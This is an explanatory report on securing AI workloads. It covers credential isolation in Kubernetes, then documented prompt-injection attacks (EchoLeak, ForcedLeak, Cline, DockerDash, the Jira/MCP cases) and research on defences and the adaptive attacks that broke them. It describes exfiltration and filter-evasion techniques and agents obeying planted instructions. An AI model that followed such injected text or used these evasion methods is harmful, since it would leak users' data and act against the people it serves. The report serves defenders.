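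A narrow workload identity limits what stolen cloud credentials can do. AWS recommends giving each application a separate cloud role (a named set of permissions) with only the permissions it needs. A program that answers questions with a model may only need to read one storage area. A training job also needs write access to save its progress, preferably in a separate area from the finished models that other programs load. The engineer should also turn off the Kubernetes token for programs that never send commands to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* shows how to do this with one line in a configuration file.

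Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes how the service gives a pod a separate identity. A program on each node intercepts the pod's request for credentials, looks up the pod's account in Kubernetes, and exchanges that information for a cloud token in the account's name. The token lasts an hour by default, which is ample time for an attacker who needs 86 seconds, but a stolen token can't be used the next day.

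This system treats accounts with matching names as one identity if their clusters are in the same Google project, so an intruder in a test cluster might get access to production data. AI workloads can also run into two smaller problems. The program that issues credentials can take a few seconds to respond to a new pod, so a container that downloads its model immediately must be able to retry. The program also handles only 500 connections at a time on each node, so a job with many processes loading data might have to wait.

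Separate identities are not enough if a pod can still get the node's credentials from the metadata service. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can prevent this by setting the service's "hop limit" to 1. Its replies can then cross only one network link, so they reach the host but usually not a container, which is typically one link further away. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* stresses that requiring the newer version of the metadata service does not prevent the theft without this limit. Administrators need to check the limit because Amazon's own setup tools have set it to 2 to let pods reach the service.

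Azure's equivalent was still a preview feature in May 2026, and Microsoft advised against using it in production. It is also awkward for AI work because a cluster can't combine it with Azure Machine Learning, with Microsoft's add-on for running AI models, or with one of Microsoft's main monitoring tools. Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* offers a simpler alternative, a network rule that stops pods from contacting the metadata address. On all three clouds, pods that use the host's network can still reach the metadata service. A training job that needs that network for speed should therefore run on nodes whose cloud role has very few permissions.

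Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may contact, is the best protection against malware that steals credentials and sends them out, as the poisoned versions of Trivy and KICS did. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that once an outbound rule applies to a pod, the pod can connect only to destinations the rule allows. If several rules apply, the pod can connect to any destination that at least one of them allows, so one broad rule can undo a careful one. Kubernetes also accepts rules that the cluster's network software doesn't enforce, and those rules have no effect. An engineer should therefore test that a forbidden connection fails.

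Egress control probably disrupts AI work more than any other control here, because many AI programs download packages and very large model files from public sites as they start. A company has to copy those files to internal storage before blocking that access. Standard Kubernetes rules also identify outside destinations by numerical address, which can change, so allowing a single public website usually requires a proxy, a server that checks the destination name in each outgoing request. An attacker can still send data out through an approved cloud storage service by renting space in it, so egress rules for storage should name the company's own storage areas wherever the cloud provider allows it.

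The strongest control is to stop containers from sharing the host's kernel. Wiz argues that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends using at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. Docker's documentation describes containers as "quite secure" by default. That may be reasonable for a company running its own software on its own machines, but the NVIDIA flaws support Wiz's view wherever strangers' images run next to valuable data.

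gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. The container's requests go to gVisor, which handles most of them itself and can pass only a short list of requests to the real kernel. GPUs are a partial exception. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it forwards approved GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so a flaw in a part of the driver that it supports is still exploitable. It might not have stopped CVE-2025-23266 either, because the vulnerable helper ran on the host and not as part of the container's program.

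gVisor works only with certain GPUs, driver versions and functions. It does not support the device files that NVIDIA uses to divide one GPU among several programs, so a company that shares GPUs this way can't simply switch. The project describes the effect on speed as negligible. That is plausible for calculations on the GPU, but moving data can be slower. A correction submitted to the project, *nvproxy*, reports that one memory setting on the host cut transfers from GPU to main memory from about 10.8 to 5.1 gigabytes per second before the fix.

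Small virtual machines give each container, or small group of containers, its own kernel. If NVIDIA's toolkit also runs inside the virtual machine, an escape like the one in 2025 gives the attacker control of that machine but not of the physical host. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* criticises these virtual machines for high idle memory use and slow startup, though gVisor is a competing technology. For GPU work, the GPU itself is often the larger cost. HYPR's *GPU Passthrough* describes the usual method, which gives a virtual machine direct access to the hardware. Other virtual machines generally can't use that GPU at the same time, so an expensive chip may sit idle between requests.

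### The same image in two clusters

Suppose Example, the company from the previous section, runs a program on Amazon's cloud that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions. The program reads the model from a storage area and looks up orders in a database, using a password stored in an environment variable. Now suppose the program's container image contains malware that collects credentials and tries to send them to an attacker.

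In the first cluster, Example has kept the default settings. Its engineers never gave the program its own cloud role, so they gave the node's role the permissions that all their programs need. In the second cluster, they have applied every control described above, and the program runs in a small virtual machine.

| Target | Default settings | Restricted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Files and AI model | Malware reads them and can change the container's copy | Malware reads them but can write only to a temporary directory |
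| Database password | Obtained | Obtained, because the program needs it |
| Kubernetes token | Obtained, but allows little | Not present |
| Cloud credentials | The node's role, with access to every program's storage and to Example's private images | The program's own role, which can read one storage area |
| Other machines | Any that accept its connections | The order database only |
| The host | Safe unless the kernel or the NVIDIA toolkit has a flaw | An escape through such a flaw probably stops at the virtual machine |
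| Sending data out | To any address | No direct route to the attacker's server |

In the first cluster, the attacker receives the database password and the node's credentials within a minute or two. The private images are useful to the attacker because they contain Example's software and perhaps keys that developers left inside. If an engineer had also turned on privileged mode, the attacker could take over the node and collect the credentials of every other pod on it.

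In the second cluster, the malware has a working database password but can't connect to the attacker's server. It could still try to leak data through the program's replies to customers, because Kubernetes allows replies on any permitted connection. An attacker posing as a customer could ask an ordinary question and receive stolen data in the reply. Example can reduce that risk by giving the program a database account that can look up one order at a time but can't list them all.

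## How injected text becomes a foothold in a public AI application

Example's customer-service program reads whatever customers type, even when it runs in the restricted cluster. If the model can look up orders or send email, an attacker may not need a poisoned image, because a well-worded message could make the model take those actions for them.

### From text to foothold

An injection has to get through four steps before the attacker gains anything:

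1. **The text reaches the model.** The attacker types it into a public chat box, or leaves it in a ticket, an email or a code repository that the application will read later.
2. **The model obeys.** It treats the text as an instruction and writes the answer or tool request that the attacker wants.
3. **Software acts on the output.** A tool runs a query or a command, or the surrounding program runs code that the model has written or opens a link.
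4. **The attacker benefits.** They can now run code on a machine, use a credential or read private data.

hackerbot-claw's attempt on ambient-code failed at the second step, because the model refused. When a model does obey, the harm depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a customer persuades Example's model to misuse its database tool. If the tool accepts only an order number, the customer may see somebody else's order. If it accepts any query, the customer may get the whole customer list. If Example also lets the model write and run small programs to work out refunds, the customer can run code inside the container and use its workload identity, just as malware in a poisoned image could.

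A chatbot with no tools and no secrets gives injected text no foothold, but developers need to check both conditions. A password in the system prompt is a secret that a user may be able to extract. The software that displays the chatbot's answers can also act on them, which makes it a tool even if the developer never thought of it as one. In a November 2024 demonstration, a prompt made DeepSeek's chatbot produce code that ran in the user's browser, which was enough to take over the user's account. The demonstration is one of 36 cases collected in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

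### The Promptware Kill Chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an intrusion, which security teams use to look for places to stop it. Brodt and colleagues call prompts that work like malware "promptware" and divide promptware attacks into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's input | A calendar invitation that Google's assistant reads |
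| Privilege escalation | A "jailbreak" gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid | A role-playing story in an email |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which files, tools and data it can reach | A 2024 test on an application with a database |
| Persistence | The instructions outlast the conversation | A false entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | ChatGPT reading orders from GitHub posts |
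| Lateral movement | The instructions spread to other users, agents or programs | An email that gets an assistant to copy it into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spends money or runs code | Code execution through GitHub Copilot |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. In this kind of attack, reconnaissance comes after entry, whereas an ordinary intruder studies the target first. An attacker who plants an injection on a web page may not know which application will read it, so they can tell the model to find out.

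Brodt and colleagues say that injected text gives the attacker a foothold in the model's input. They use "foothold" more loosely than most security teams would accept, since text alone can't run code or use a credential. The attacker usually gets those abilities only in the seventh stage, when an ordinary intrusion can begin. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-using Claude and the coding agent Devin, a web page led the agent to run a program that connected to the attacker's server. The attacker then controlled the machine through that program and no longer needed the model.

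The 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went through four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 onward. No case went through more than five. That makes 22 attacks with at least four stages, although the figure is "at least twenty-one" in the paper's abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction.

The rise shows that attacks have become more elaborate as products have gained memory and tools. Nearly all the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the rise isn't evidence that criminals use these attacks. Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, did give away $47,000 on the 482nd attempt, but that was in a public game whose makers had invited people to try.

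### Direct injection into programs that run code

The simplest way to turn a prompt into code execution is to find an application that runs whatever code its model writes. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of an attack on a website that solves mathematical problems. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, the model writes a program to solve it, and the website runs the program. An attacker can word a "problem" so that the model writes a program that copies or encrypts the website's database.

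Tong Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith to find such applications. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes it as a static analysis tool, meaning it examines source code without running it. LLMSmith looks for a route through the code from a function that accepts a user's question to one that executes commands. It searched frameworks, which provide ready-made parts for building language-model applications. A flaw in a framework can affect every application that uses the faulty part.

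*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises the team's early results, which were 13 flaws in six frameworks. Twelve let an attacker run code, and one let an attacker read and write files. The team's finished paper, published in 2024, reported a total of 20 flaws in 11 frameworks.

The team also tested 51 working applications through their public interfaces. It broke into 17, running code on 16 and injecting a database command into the other. The success rate among all applications is probably lower than this one-third, because the researchers had picked applications that looked likely to have the flaw.

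An attacker who runs code on such a server can reach anything that malware in a poisoned image could reach, often including the API key the application uses to access its paid model.

### Support tickets and web forms

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's help-desk software. Customers submit tickets through a public page, and staff answer them from inside the company. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on staff who use an AI assistant to handle those tickets. The assistant got its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.

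Cato's researchers submitted a ticket containing an injection, as any customer could. When a support engineer asked the assistant to handle the ticket, the model followed the injected instructions. It used the engineer's access to read internal information and wrote what it found into a reply on the ticket, which the researchers could then read on the public page. They did not need an account inside the company or direct access to the assistant.

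This is close to MITRE's definition of prompt infiltration through a public-facing application. Every piece of software worked as its makers intended. The attacker obtained data but couldn't run code. The data could still provide a foothold if one of the internal tickets contained a password.

A similar ticket can do more harm when a more powerful assistant reads it. In August 2025, the security company Zenity used a Jira ticket to attack Cursor, an AI programming tool that works on a developer's files. Brodt and colleagues list the result as credential theft.

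Attackers can inject text through a sales form as well as a ticket. In an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers put an injection in the enquiry form that companies using Salesforce place on their websites. Salesforce's AI agent later read the enquiry along with the company's customer records. The agent could send data only to approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5.

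### EchoLeak and email

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. The victim only had to use Copilot as usual.

The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a filter for injections, so Aim worded the instructions as if they were for the human reader and never mentioned AI. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with confidential documents and passed both to the model.

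The model followed the instructions by adding a picture to its answer. The picture's web address contained text from the confidential documents. The employee's browser automatically requested that address to load the picture, which sent the text out with the request.

Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but Aim found a link format that the software missed. The browser also loaded images only from approved addresses, but Aim used a Microsoft service on the approved list to pass the request on to the attacker's server.

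Microsoft fixed the flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, before Aim published it. Microsoft also said that no customer had been attacked. Like the Jira attack, it gave the attacker data but no way to run code. Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers. The data left when Copilot displayed an image, which a developer listing its tools would probably not have counted as one. Brodt and colleagues classify EchoLeak as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox and Copilot can retrieve it again for a later question.

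### Cline's release process

Cline is an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up a pipeline in which Claude sorted the problem reports ("issues") posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one. The pipeline pasted each issue's title into Claude's instructions and let Claude run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that an attacker could use a title to get Claude to install a software package they had chosen. Installing a package can run code, so this would give the attacker a foothold on the machine that ran the pipeline.

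That machine didn't have the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache of downloaded files with the pipeline that published a new test version every night. An attacker could poison the cache, wait for the nightly release to use it, and steal the publishing tokens. The attack on TanStack in May used a poisoned cache in much the same way, although it began with a code change and involved no language model.

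Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline's developers removed the sorting pipeline the same day. They also tried to revoke the publishing tokens but missed one. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on users' computers. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

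OpenClaw isn't malware, so the attack did much less damage than it could have. The attacker could have used the same token to send users a program that stole their passwords. Khan believes someone else found his experiments on GitHub and tried the technique on Cline before he published it. Injection is therefore the most likely way the attacker got the token, though Cline has not released a full record of the theft.

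Injected text in a repository can also change the code. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a GitHub issue could lead GitHub's Copilot to add a backdoor to a project. The change looked ordinary enough to get past a human reviewer.

### DockerDash, an injection inside a container image

DockerDash, an attack that Noma Security published in February 2026, combines a poisoned container image with prompt injection. It targeted Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant, which answers questions about a user's images and containers.

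An image can have labels, which are short notes such as the maintainer's name. Labels don't run as code, so they had always been harmless. But when a user asked Gordon about an image, Gordon also read its labels. Noma wrote instructions in a label, and Gordon treated them as a request to use its tools. It passed the request to Docker's MCP gateway, the program that runs those tools, and the gateway carried it out without asking the user.

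On the command line, the attacker could make Gordon run Docker commands with the user's permissions. Control of Docker, for example through its socket, often amounts to control of the whole computer. In the desktop program, Gordon had only read access, but it could collect details of the user's containers and settings and send them out.

The user never had to start the poisoned image, so admission control, which checks images only when a cluster starts them, would not have helped. Pinning would not have helped either, because the digest only verifies that the image, including the attacker's text in its labels, is unchanged. A vulnerability scanner would have found nothing, because the image need not contain faulty software.

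Docker fixed the problem in November 2025, before Noma published its findings. Gordon now asks the user before it runs a tool. It also no longer displays images from user-supplied URLs, which closes a route like the one EchoLeak used. There are no public reports of a criminal using DockerDash.

Cline is the only one of these cases in which an attacker reached real users. The others show that an attack path exists under conditions the researchers chose. Several teams have searched the web to find out how often people try prompt injection outside the laboratory.

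### Injections on the open web

In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. The team first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling an AI to disregard its instructions. Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to pick out the ones that seemed out of place on their page. People then checked the results.

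Many of the injections were pranks. Others were written to make AI systems recommend a business or stay away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and Google found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

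For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They then sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

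| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only the last two purposes, which account for about 1% of the total, resemble an attempt to gain a foothold or steal something. Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted only the system text. Website operators wrote most of the injections, apparently to keep AI crawlers away from their sites. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Even the smaller models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed such text in at most 8% of trials.

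Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports more alarming results from the company's own monitoring of web traffic. The largest group of intents it counted, at 28.6%, only asks for irrelevant output, but 14.2% are attempts to destroy data and 9.5% are attempts to get past an AI content checker. Unit 42 doesn't state how many injections it found. The percentages are close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so the total could be small, though larger totals would also fit. A security company's monitoring also probably picks up more malicious sites than a general archive does.

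Unit 42's most detailed example is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI advertisement checker that a compliance team had already approved the page. The attacker hid them in different ways, including invisible text and code that assembled the words only after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no case of such an attack fooling a working advertisement checker.

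Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Repeated wording across websites is weak evidence that these injections are organised. Researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found the same wording on several domains and took it as a sign of "organized tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, and the most common template is a request for random numbers. Website owners may be copying a popular trick from each other.

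None of these searches could reach help desks, mailboxes or private code repositories. An attacker who wants to break into one company has little reason to leave an injection on a public page and hope that the company's agent visits it. The searches are good evidence that people have been experimenting on the open web with little skill, but they provide almost no evidence about the routes used against Jira, Copilot and Cline.

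### Alibaba Cloud's messages to visiting agents

An injection can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to run Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned a long block of English text written for the agent instead of the usual answers, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

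The text contained requests for the agent to provide the computer's login name and internet address, the email address in the developer's code records, and the location of the project's repository. It also contained requests for the agent's model, current task, instructions and available tools. The agent didn't need any of this information to do what the developer had asked. The developer didn't supply it, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did.

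He repeated the requests with a different program and checked the server's certificate, which was valid. The text appeared only when a request included the exact string that identifies Alibaba's tool. These checks suggest that Alibaba's own service sent the text, although they come from one person's computer and another user couldn't reproduce the result.

Alibaba confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such messages. It said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to stop sending these requests as prompts. The Hacker News notes that this explanation is incomplete, because the developer could also get the text with a single request.

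Alibaba didn't ask for passwords, and nothing suggests it meant to break into anyone's computer. But an attacker doing reconnaissance would want the same list of an agent's instructions and tools. The case also shows that checking where text comes from isn't enough. The certificate correctly identified Alibaba's server, but the agent still had no good reason to follow instructions in the answer to a routine query.

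### Whether these are ordinary software flaws

Many of these cases depend on a mistake that would be dangerous even without a language model. A server shouldn't run code that a stranger has influenced, and a release pipeline shouldn't share a cache with a pipeline that strangers can start. On this view, "prompt injection" is a new name for familiar security flaws, and developers should fix them with the usual methods.

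*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for this objection. The researchers collected 295 security notices that mentioned language-model software and were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common flaws were familiar, such as letting outsiders insert code or commands and loading data in a way that can run code. The researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models.

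They then classified a random sample of 100 notices by the risks that language models bring. Supply-chain problems accounted for 44%, models with excessive powers for 20% and prompt injection for 18%. Many flaws in AI software therefore have little to do with manipulating a model with text. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects 116 flaws, similarly separates those with a model "in the loop" from those in the surrounding software.

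But security notices are a biased sample for this question, because developers publish them when they have found an error in their code. The Jira demonstration involved no such error, so a collection of notices would tend to leave out cases like it. Shifat and colleagues also point out that the standard labels describe the coding error but not whether an attacker reached it through a model.

Looking at the cases one by one gives a mixed answer.

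| Case | Carried out by | Weakness outside the model | Change that closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith's applications | Researchers | The server runs code the model wrote | Run that code in isolation |
| Jira Service Management | Researchers | No bug, but the assistant has all of the engineer's access | Give it less access when it reads tickets |
| ForcedLeak | Researchers | A lapsed domain was still on the approved list | Remove the domain |
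| EchoLeak | Researchers | The link filter missed one kind of link | Correct the filter and shorten the approved list |
| Cline | Unknown attacker | Strangers could start an agent with a shell, and pipelines shared a cache | Remove the shell and separate the caches |
| DockerDash | Researchers | Tools ran without the user's approval | Ask the user first |

The objection is right about where to start, because every case has a remedy outside the model, and most work however cleverly the attacker words the injection. Asking the user for approval is the weakest remedy, since people often approve requests without reading them. A company that treats such a report as the model maker's problem may leave a dangerous tool in place while it waits for a better model.

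But closing one route for sending data out doesn't stop the model from following instructions planted by outsiders. Six months after EchoLeak, Noma Security published a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, in which a shared document or calendar invitation was enough to make the assistant leak company data. Microsoft's fix to its link filter would not have protected Google's customers, or a Microsoft customer whose assistant could send data out another way.

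SQL injection has a fix that removes its cause, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection ever will. A developer who receives a report of a prompt injection should therefore fix the faulty filter or function, then consider what else an attacker who chose the model's next request could do with its tools.

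## Making the model and its filters resist injected instructions

An injection fails if the model ignores it, as happened when hackerbot-claw tried to redirect Claude's code review at ambient-code. To make this more likely, developers train the model to rank instructions by source, mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it, run classifiers on inputs and outputs, and check tool calls before running them.

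### Training the model to rank instructions

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises the ranking of instruction sources that several AI companies have published. The rules that the model's maker trained into it come first, followed by the platform's system text, the application developer's instructions and the user's messages. Tool output, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and text that a user quotes inside a message have no authority. Text from a lower source, however official it sounds, should not override an instruction from a higher one.

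To teach this ranking, developers put injections into practice tasks and train the model to respond correctly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the main methods. In one, the model learns to imitate the answer it would have given if the injection had not been there. In another, it sees a hijacked answer beside a faithful one and learns to prefer the faithful one. A third uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task itself and receives a reward for success:

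reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model finishes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Otherwise each is 0. The model therefore earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

Training a model to resist injections is harder than training it to refuse harmful requests from users, because an agent that finds an injection in an email has to ignore it and still use the rest of the email. An agent that obeys the injection and one that ignores it but then gives up both earn 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. Models trained in these ways can also become overcautious. He et al. found that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after learning by imitation.

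The ranking also works only if the model recognises where text came from. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to judge this by how the text sounds, so they may give an injection written like a system message the authority of a real one.

### Markers, classifiers and tool-call checks

Marking text makes its source clearer to the model. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, adds markers to the model's input and tells the model which parts to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to stray from it. Both methods add little overhead and need no retraining.

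A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model trained on examples to tell injections from harmless text. Developers can run it on incoming text, the main model's output or both. It works with any main model, but it can block legitimate work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that a detector such as PromptGuard discards the email it flags. An attacker who adds an injection to a customer's email thread could stop the assistant from seeing the customer's question.

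Data Sentinel, another detector, tests how a model responds to the incoming text instead of looking for suspicious wording. It asks the model to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it.

MELON detects injected instructions by running the agent twice and comparing its tool calls. It first runs the agent normally, then runs it again on the same tool output but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise that output. Summarising an email doesn't require sending money, so if both runs try to send money, the instruction probably came from the email.

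### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Developers have often tested such defences with static attacks, which are fixed lists of injections that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the injection with knowledge of the defence and usually revises it after each failure. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks against eight defences and got past each one more than half the time.

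*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, covering 12 published defences, by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed injections, scored how close each came to success, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested the changes. In another, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better attacks. The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

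Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating trusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
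| MELON | Comparing tool calls | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

The other two, which were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, failed in 98% and 100% of cases. In static tests, by contrast, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%.

Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so one successful attack presented the malicious step as an access check that the task required. Successful attacks on StruQ often imitated system messages. Injections that looked like dull office notes got past the classifiers, which could not have caught them without also flagging many genuine notes. Against MELON, the attacker added a condition that told any program producing a summary to ignore the instruction, so the malicious tool call appeared only in the real run.

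On a subset of the defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the hundreds of human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A single attacker would not do as well as the whole group.

The researchers gave their attackers favorable conditions, with no tight limit on computing power. Against the classifiers, the automated attacker could see a confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger writing to a company's help desk could not. But keeping MELON's design secret would not have protected it, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked.

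Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unskilled attackers. Most injections on the open web are crude, so a classifier may stop much of what a public application receives. But it can't be the only protection for a tool that could do serious harm.

### What has held up since

The best published result since then for training under adaptive attack is PIPETTE, by He and colleagues. It rewards an attacking model for finding new kinds of attack, then trains an agent to resist them by checking before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Adaptive attackers that made about 250 attempts per task succeeded on between 0% and 10% of 40 tasks, depending on the model. The trained agents could still do ordinary work. One of them, Qwen3-4B, completed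 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training.

This improves on the defences that failed in 2025, but the test was easier in some ways. A small model, with about 4 billion parameters, wrote the adaptive attacks, and no human contestants took part. With only 40 tasks, a model that resisted every attack could still have a true failure rate of several per cent. Meta SecAlign also looked strong at first and then failed, which is a reason to wait for outsiders to attack PIPETTE before relying on it.

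Large commercial models also seem to resist most static attacks but remain vulnerable to some adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request with a fixed method almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. The study concerned users asking for harmful content, so it is only indirect evidence about injection.

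*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests agents directly with a benchmark of 21 scenarios. An attacking model sees how the agent responded and changes its approach in the next round. When only the attacker's first message was counted, the success rate was 0–1%, so a developer who ran only that part of the test might have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

### Success rates for commercial models

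OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which describes the company's own pre-release tests, calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in only about 0.05% of direct attempts against Sol. The rate was higher when injections arrived through tools and outside content, as they would in an agent that reads support tickets.

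In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. But on tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models, so a record on one benchmark doesn't mean a model is safer in every setting.

Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an unusually detailed breakdown of injection results, which VentureBeat summarised. LivePI, an independent test of indirect injection, covered the same model and four others in May. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists rates from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026) gives the results for injections that arrived through a group chat.

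| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in chat | Automated attempts | About 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | First attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Operating a computer screen | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
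| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI, all settings | Overall rate | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, all settings | Overall rate | 29.6% |
| All five LivePI models | LivePI, group chat | 15 cases each | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores anywhere from 0% to 100% in this table, so a single figure means little on its own. The first and seventh rows don't show that OpenAI's model is hundreds of times safer than Google's, because one row counts direct attacks in a chat and the other counts indirect attacks in several settings.

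Tests also differ in less obvious ways. One may count the share of attempts that succeed, while another counts the share of tasks that an attacker eventually breaks. Success can mean that the model printed a certain phrase or that it made a damaging tool call. Zorz reports that He and colleagues chose their 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. Attacks would probably succeed less often on ordinary tasks. Some tests also use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes.

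Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than most of those in the table. A developer comparing models should look for results from the same test, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards, in a setting close to their own application.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

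1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that figure is about 10%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

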